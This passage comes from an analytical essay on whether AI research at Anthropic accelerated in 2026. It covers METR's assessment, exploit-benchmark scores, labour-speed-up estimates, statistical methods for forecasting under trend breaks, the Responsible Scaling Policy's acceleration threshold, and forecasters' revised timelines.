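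Britain's AI Security Institute also couldn't tell whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 marked a new trend in cyber capabilities or a one-time jump. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time for these capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Both models then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

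Later models offer a better way to tell, because Anthropic kept updating both sizes of model. These are their results on two tests of writing exploits, with safeguards off:

| Model | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score (out of 16) | Working exploits in Firefox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 9.90 | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 3.66 | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 5.45 | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 10.80 | 88.4% |
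| Opus 5 | July | 10.14 | 52.4% |

In May, Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as generally much less capable than Mythos Preview at hacking, as you would expect if the jump came from the larger model. But by July the Opus models had caught up on ExploitBench and closed much of the gap on Firefox. Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained Opus 5 for hacking.

A forecaster who tracked only the Mythos models would have seen a jump followed by modest gains, while one who tracked only the Opus models would have seen no jump in April and a very steep rise by July. The larger model led on ExploitBench by about three months. This looks like a level shift for the frontier, but a level shift doesn't explain why the smaller models then improved so quickly.

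### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

In July, Anthropic still saw no AI-driven doubling. It reported that AI helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgment, and that its internal measures showed no sudden change with Opus 5.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was technically consistent with the private estimate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close that estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July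 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By then METR was already examining the evidence itself, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR didn't have unrestricted access to unreleased models or internal systems.

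METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

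METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is strong evidence against extending Todd's large-training-run explanation to the whole year. Mythos could still have been unusually large for its date, because a single early jump in compute is different from faster growth.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. This is the least certain figure in the assessment. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers it quotes mentioned hiring as a main cause, and another favored a cause that Anthropic redacted.

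Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could disclose that redactions existed and describe some of what they covered. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

The hidden evidence deserves some weight, because METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But outsiders can't check the reasoning for attributing the faster progress to AI.

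METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included scores from other developers. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The same difference would arise if Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, as Todd suggested in the spring.

Two other measures give mixed support. TasteVal found a much sharper break in experimental judgment, at an OpenAI model in December 2025, so the speed-up may not be confined to Anthropic. But METR's horizons for public models were doubling every 3.6 months in November, about the same pace as in 2024 and 2025. If general progress had doubled in speed, the doubling time would probably be closer to two months. The harder tasks make this comparison rough, but METR's result still conflicts with the evidence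 for a general speed-up.

### Why the unreleased models mattered

A one-off jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could reasonably explain the data from public models alone, as Mowshowitz grants. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but made a jump alone much harder to believe.

Anthropic's old pace was about 15 points a year. If progress jumped once and then returned to that pace, a model in October would be about 8 points above Mythos Preview. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, it would be nearly 15 points above. The unreleased models extended the series into the months when these two projections were diverging.

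An unreleased model has no release date, so someone has to choose another date for it. If earlier models are plotted at their release dates and the latest ones two months before they would have come out, a year of ordinary progress will seem to have taken ten months. Progress will then look 1.2 times as fast, even though its pace hasn't changed.

Unfinished models can also score too low. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month's progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guessed that the score understated the model's ability, because Anthropic intended it for internal use and may not have trained it in a broad range of skills. If so, correcting the score would make the recent slope steeper.

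### A jump and a smaller change of slope

Two days after METR's assessment appeared, the online commenter dprkay (2026) offered a compromise in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrawing METR's chart with a large jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one. This version fit quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to put Mythos to use raised the ratio to 1.69.

The compromise is plausible because it explains why Mythos was so much better than Opus 4.7 without attributing the whole year's gain to one large model. But including a jump adds a parameter, which would tend to improve the fit even if no real jump occurred, and dprkay accepts that the pattern could be noise.

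If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025, Opus 4.6, which came before Mythos, should have been almost 5 points above the old line by February. But when Anthropic moved the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the slope before the breakpoint rose only from 15.5 to 15.7 points a year. A model 5 points above the line would probably have raised that slope by a point or more. The scores may be off by a few points, so this doesn't rule out an earlier acceleration, but it favours a large jump in April over a clean change of slope in October.

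Without the Mythos models, dprkay's trend line rises 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be using Mythos to train the Opus models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. The steep Opus line would then be partly a delayed result of the April jump.

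A smooth acceleration is also possible. dprkay notes that several straight lines, each steeper than the last, amount to superexponential growth. If Anthropic's pace had risen evenly from 15 points a year in October 2025 and averaged 29, it would have reached 43 by October 2026. Each explanation then gives a different forecast for the following year:

| Explanation | Pace in October 2026 | Gain by October 2027 |
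|---|---|---|
| The index exaggerated progress, and the true pace never changed | 15 points a year | 15 points |
| Jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25 | 25 |
| Slope 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 | 29 | 29 |
| Pace rising evenly since October 2025 | 43 | 57 |

New scores will quickly distinguish the first and last rows from the middle two, but distinguishing the middle two from each other will take longer. Suppose Anthropic produces a model every month, each score has an independent error of 2 points, and the true pace is 25. A year of scores would then have only about an even chance of ruling out a pace of 29.

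Other data could distinguish one jump from a steeper line sooner. If Mythos jumped because it was larger, plotting AECI against training compute should remove most of the jump and leave any gain from better research. METR has seen the compute figures, but they aren't public. Anthropic could also train an Opus-sized model with its current methods but without any data from Mythos. If that model matched the recent Opus line, Opus models catching up to Mythos couldn't explain the line's steepness.

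### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The day after METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra drew on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to argue that if AI doubles overall progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra measures progress by effective compute, whose growth on a log scale is the sum of growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to supply all of the extra progress:

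speed-up in efficiency growth = 2 + (growth rate of compute) / (growth rate of efficiency)

If compute and efficiency grew equally fast before the acceleration, efficiency must now grow three times as fast as before. If efficiency had been growing twice as fast as compute, it must now grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

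Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

This is enough to start the acceleration but not to sustain it, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Suppose efficiency normally grows 2.8-fold a year, and AI makes that growth 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency will then be about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. If β equals λ in the feedback equation, sustaining the pace will take 2.2 times as much labour, which raises the required increase from about 6-fold to almost 14-fold. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold and stresses that substantially more or less is plausible.

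Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten, and the speed-up would have to cover thinking and reading as well as coding. By contrast, *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

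The amount of labour needed depends heavily on METR's estimate of the acceleration. If compute and efficiency used to grow equally fast, a 1.5-fold acceleration needs four times the labour, a 1.9-fold one about eight times, and a 2.8-fold one 21 times, even before easy ideas run out. The 1.4-fold figure for all developers needs only about three times. Public estimates of past growth imply that more labour is needed. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, doubling the rate of progress would require efficiency to grow 3.6 times as fast, which would take about 13 times the labour.

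The weight given to labour matters even more. Cotra, Todd and Anthropic convert labour into progress quite differently. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, their figures imply:

| Whose conversion | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | About 6-fold | 2.6 times as fast |
| Cotra | About 10-fold | 2.1 times as fast |
| Anthropic, in April | About 40-fold | 1.6 times as fast |

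The last column uses a twelvefold speed-up because Anthropic's staff now informally report about that much. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. But under Anthropic's April conversion, a speed-up of that size would explain only part of the doubling. Either that conversion was too pessimistic, the staff underestimate how much AI helps them, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

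Self-reports are a poor way to choose among these. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Todd also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A tenfold speed-up today isn't enough to support that extrapolation. AI's help with research would also have to keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find, and one year of index scores can't show that it will.

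The tenfold figure would be easier to test. Anthropic could give similar research projects to comparable teams with the same compute budget, and let only some teams use its latest models. Projects vary a lot, but if AI made researchers ten times as fast, even a small trial should show it.

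## Forecasting while the cause is unknown

A year of new scores from Anthropic might not be enough to tell a small acceleration from a slightly larger one, and companies and governments have to plan before then. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than the fast case would leave, or if it assumes that everything important happens in 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer. Similarly, a forecaster who won't learn the cause of a surprise in time can look for methods that do tolerably well whichever explanation is right.

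### Why shifts do more damage than poor equations

Economists face this problem in every recession. Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that forecasts fail badly mainly because of *location shifts*, lasting changes in the average around which a series moves, and rarely because of a poor equation alone. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reviews the argument and illustrates it with forecasts of British growth and unemployment during a recession.

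Take a series that keeps returning to an average, μ:

y(t) = μ + ρ(y(t−1) − μ) + noise

Suppose the average μ is 10 and ρ is 0.8, so four fifths of any deviation from the average remains in the next period. A forecaster who wrongly uses 0.5 for ρ will forecast too low when the series is above its average and too high when it is below. Those errors cancel over time. Leaving out a variable similarly does little harm if the variable's average stays the same, because the fitted μ already includes its typical effect.

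Now suppose the forecaster has the right equation, but the average moves from 10 to 20. Once the series has settled around 20, the old equation gives 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 for the next period, which is 2 too low. Later one-period forecasts are also 2 too low on average, so the errors don't cancel out. The equation's forecast for ten periods ahead is about 11, because it pulls the series back toward the old average. Crude rules, such as repeating the latest growth rate, soon stop depending on the old average, which would explain why they often beat elaborate economic forecasts.

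A trend has no fixed average, so the argument must be restated in terms of gains before it applies to AI. On a log scale, or on an index like the ECI, a steady trend has a constant average gain per period. A slope change permanently shifts that average, so the old trend line gets further from the data every month. A level shift produces one unusual gain and leaves the old line too low by a fixed amount.

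Applying the argument to AI progress also weakens it. If the true curve is accelerating, the average gain rises a little every period without any break, and a straight-line forecast will repeatedly miss on the same side. A poor equation can therefore cause systematic failure on its own when the data are trending, so Clements and Hendry's argument doesn't show that a break caused an AI surprise. Their remedies are still useful because most don't require the forecaster to know the cause.

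### Adapting to one high score

Suppose an index has long risen by 3 points a quarter, with random errors of 2 points. Its scores for the last eight quarters are 104, 105, 109, 112, 114, 119, 123 and 130. The old trend line gives 121 and 124 for the last two quarters, so the newest score is 6 points above it. The forecaster wants to predict the score a year later, in quarter 12.

If the last two scores were lucky, the forecast is 136, the value on the old trend line. If the index jumped by 6 points in quarter 8, the forecast is 142. If the pace doubled after quarter 6, the forecast is 154.

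The simplest remedy is *intercept correction*, which adds the latest residual to every future forecast. Here that gives 136 + 6 = 142. The forecaster keeps the old slope but starts from where the series is now.

Another option is to ignore the line and extend recent changes. The index gained 11 points in the last two quarters, or 5.5 a quarter, so a year later it would be at 130 + 22 = 152. Using only the last quarter's gain of 7 would give 158.

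The forecaster can also refit the line to a shorter *estimation window*. A line fitted to the last four scores rises by 5.2 points a quarter and gives a forecast of 150. A forecaster who can't choose can average the four forecasts, including the old line's, which gives 145.

| Method | Forecast | Error if the scores were lucky | Error after a level shift | Error after a slope change | Typical error when nothing unusual happens |
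|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 136 | 0 | −6 | −18 | 2.0 |
| Intercept correction | 142 | +6 | 0 | −12 | 2.8 |
| Recent changes | 152 | +16 | +10 | −2 | 7.5 |
| Last four scores | 150 | +14 | +8 | −4 | 5.4 |
| Average of the four | 145 | +9 | +3 | −9 | 3.8 |

The average is not the best choice under any single explanation, but its largest possible error is 9 points, compared with at least 12 for every other method.

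The last column shows how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using the methods every quarter, including all the quarters with no break. These figures are for an old line that is known exactly. Intercept correction protects against a break with little loss of accuracy, because it adds only one random error to the forecast. Extending recent changes nearly quadruples the typical error, because a lucky score raises both the starting point and the slope, and the forecast multiplies the mistaken slope by four quarters.

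In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle and Clements derived the bias and variance of robust forecasting methods separately for measurement errors, one-off shocks and lasting shifts. AI forecasters need to separate these cases too, because a faulty benchmark score will most distort the forecasts of the methods that recover fastest from a slope change.

Choosing a window involves a trade-off even when the forecaster knows what happened. M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007) that including some data from before a known break can improve forecasts, because the extra data can reduce random error by more than they add bias. In the example, suppose someone knows that the pace doubled right after quarter 6. A line through the scores from quarters 6 to 8 gives the right forecast on average but typically misses by 7.4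 points. Adding quarter 5 makes the forecast 4.2 points too low on average but reduces the typical miss to 6.8 points. Adding quarter 4 as well raises the typical miss to 8.4 points, so the best window here starts at quarter 5, one quarter before the pace changed.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizons was a hedge of this kind. Because the recent trend might have been faster than the long-run one, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. METR's best figure in November, 27 hours, was close to that median. The forecast may still turn out too low on the original, easier kind of task, but the hedge looks better now than it did in March.

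### Weighing the explanations

An equal average makes sense only if the forecaster has no idea which explanation is right. To set the weights with Bayes' rule, the forecaster starts with a prior probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation is true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the same index, rising 12 points a year, produces a score 6 points above the line. The next score is back on the old line, and the four after that rise twice as fast as before. Anthropic's 2026 models followed a loosely similar path, with Mythos, then Opus 4.7, then a steeper run. The priors and chances below are invented:

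| | Measurement fault | Accelerating curve | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 45% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of one score 6 points high | 10% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that the next is on the old line | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the next four rise twice as fast | 1% | 20% | 1% | 50% |

"Measurement fault" includes a lucky score. Slope change has the lowest prior because lasting changes of pace have been rare in other technologies, while small jumps have been common. A smooth curve drifts from the forecast gradually, so it rarely produces a sudden 6-point gap. After a level shift, the next score should be high too, unless the next AI model is smaller. In the last row, four quarterly scores with 2-point errors measure the pace to within about 3.6 points a year, so errors alone are very unlikely to make a pace of 12 points a year look like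 24. The 1% covers a second faulty test or a second jump.

For the first score, the products are 0.045, 0.0075, 0.12 and 0.02, which sum to 0.1925. The probability of a level shift is therefore 0.12/0.1925, or 62%. To turn the probabilities into a forecast, suppose that in the year after the last of these scores the index would gain 12 points under a measurement fault or a level shift, 24 under a slope change and 30 under an accelerating curve.

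| | Measurement fault | Accelerating curve | Level shift | Slope change | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | 45% | 15% | 30% | 10% | 15.9 |
| After the high score | 23% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 13.9 |
| After the return to the line | 62% | 5% | 28% | 5% | 13.5 |
| After four steeper scores | 15% | 24% | 7% | 54% | 22.9 |

The high score *lowers* the expected pace because a one-off jump explains it best. Given these numbers, steepening the trend line in response would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, although the steeper line turned out to be right a year later.

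Forecasters should also report the spread around the final forecast of 22.9. None of the explanations predicts that value, and there is still about a one in five chance that the pace never changed and the gain will be 12.

Using different priors changes the diagnosis more than the forecast. A sceptic might start with 2% on slope change, 60% on measurement, 28% on a level shift and 10% on an accelerating curve. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development might start with 30% on slope change, 25% on measurement, 25% on a level shift and 20% on an accelerating curve.

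| Forecaster | Slope change, before | Slope change, after all six scores | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2% | 21% | 20.0 |
| First example | 10% | 54% | 22.9 |
| Expects a takeoff | 30% | 78% | 24.2 |

After six scores they still disagree about what happened, but their forecasts for the next year differ by only about a fifth. The sceptic has moved much of the weight to the accelerating curve, which also implies fast progress. Their forecasts for three years ahead would differ more, because the curve keeps getting steeper.

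One piece of outside evidence can matter more than the priors. Suppose the forecaster learns that the testers replaced some tasks before the last four scores, and so raises the estimated chance of such a run under a measurement fault from 1% to 20%. The probability of a measurement fault then rises from 15% to 77%, and the expected gain falls to 14.9. Asking the testers what they changed would therefore help more than arguing about the priors.

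### Acting on an unproven acceleration

Deciding whether to act on a probability requires comparing the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose that introducing safeguards for a fast pace does 1 unit of harm if the alarm was false, and that introducing them too late does 9. If p is the probability of the fast pace, acting is worthwhile when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10%.

In the first example, the two explanations that imply fast progress have a combined probability of 14% after the high score, just under 10% after the return to the line, and 79% at the end. A company that followed the rule would introduce its safeguards, withdraw them and introduce them again. That is tolerable for extra logging, which staff can switch on and off, but impractical for a security programme that takes a year to build. Slow measures therefore have to start on weaker evidence and continue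 even if a later score returns to the line.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a real rule of this kind. The version in force since 8 July lists two ways for AI research to cross its threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration", which requires both of the following:

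- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than hiring, compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration.

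In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified what it meant by doubling after readers found the original wording unclear.

The demanding baseline guards against false alarms, because a company can't declare a doubling from a single high score or by comparing itself with one unusually slow year. The policy also guards against missed breaks by requiring Anthropic only to find it plausible, not to prove, that AI caused the doubling. Setting a lower standard for the cause seems right, because scores can establish the pace fairly well within a year, but the cause may stay in dispute for much longer.

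Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of the company that Anthropic had already met it. In the policy's example, METR's best estimate of 1.9 would mean that effective compute grows 65-fold rather than 81-fold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 would mean growth of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. That range is so wide that the difference between 1.9 and 2 is a poor reason to wait.

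The cause is still disputed. nostalgebraist points out that the pace of progress at the field's frontier has not doubled twice, and suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was the same boost from reasoning models that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up. The cause matters for forecasts because a boost from reinforcement learning could run out, while one from AI labour might compound. METR favours the AI labour explanation, based on mostly secret evidence. Under the policy, the threshold would still apply even if nostalgebraist's explanation were more likely, as long as AI labour remained a plausible cause.

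Crossing the threshold doesn't stop development. Anthropic's plan for this level includes ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work that AI would search for threats, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends more for the industry, including a strong argument that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic won't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. If that's right, some responses do harm even when the alarm is true, and the 9-to-1 ratio above is too simple for them.

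The policy also suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with milder safeguards might be sensible. These would suit the evidence better than a single threshold at a doubling, because a forecaster's confidence usually rises in steps.

### What forecasters changed in November 2026

METR's assessment gave everyone the same surprise at the same time. AI Futures Project reacted most strongly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues had hardly changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their simulation, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less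 than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues treated the speed-up as a real change. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

The group used several methods to reach its forecast. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated led to late 2027, and staff reports of productivity led to mid-2028. The group also reran the existing simulation and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which had a median of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates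 moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most of the remaining runs had. As with Mythos, matching a single data point set the level but barely constrained the growth rate.

Keeping the runs that match assumes that the simulation was sound and that an unlikely outcome occurred. But a forecast that gave an event less than a 4% chance may be wrong. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the simulation was badly misspecified, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up if it was. If the chance of the speed-up under a sound simulation was 4%, seeing it raises the probability of misspecification to about 45%. The group looked for faults in the simulation's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions.

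Using several methods here protects against error less than it seems to, because most of them depend on the same few months of data, largely from Anthropic, and could all be wrong together. The figure of 1.7 is also very uncertain. If AI's share of the acceleration is 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a figure between about 1.2 and 2.6.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that many of the revisions corrected an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting their faster pace for months. Forecasters should have updated on METR's assessment only to the extent that it differed from what those reports already implied.

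The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel identified a mistaken assumption. Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR, a sevenfold rise over one summer in what OpenAI's heaviest users spent on coding agents, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But Patel's main reason for the change is mathematics, where AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

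Patel had wondered why AI models with such broad knowledge made no discoveries. The models then began making discoveries while still unable to ask deep new questions, so a great deal of progress must be possible without that ability. Patel argues that the ability matters even less in AI research, because developers mostly want a training recipe that works and don't need to know why it does. On this view, the progress in mathematics was a real change, and the forecasting error came from an overly demanding idea of what research requires.

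The analogy leaves out how much compute checking can take. A computer can verify a formal proof with little compute, but testing a training method may take a large run on scarce chips, and small runs can give misleading results. Patel (2026) also keeps some earlier doubts, saying in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI models lack basic learning abilities, that this limits their productivity, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work.

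Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day that AI Futures Project published its position. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. Part of their objection is that most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They also distinguish AI's capabilities from its effects on society, and expect people and organizations to set the pace of those effects. Their earlier reasoning already placed the bottlenecks at that later stage, so they accept rapid change in AI itself without treating it as a fault in that reasoning.

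A rejected paper counts against Patel's forecast only if AI progress needs the kind of work that goes into a good paper. If persistent trial and error on well-defined problems is enough, both could be right about what AI can do and still disagree about 2027.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revised least. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a 10–20% chance that a runaway loop in software begins within three years. In such a loop, AI would keep improving AI by many orders of magnitude with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil accepts that AI is advancing quickly, and expects models within a year that can beat any game sold on Steam, a large online store, but doesn't think there is enough evidence to give that loop high credence.

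Patel put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Moving from 20% to 50% raises the odds from 1 to 4 to even, so Erdil would need evidence that is about four times as likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. A steeper capability trend may not be enough, because a feedback loop that levels off at two or three times the old pace could produce the same scores for the first year.
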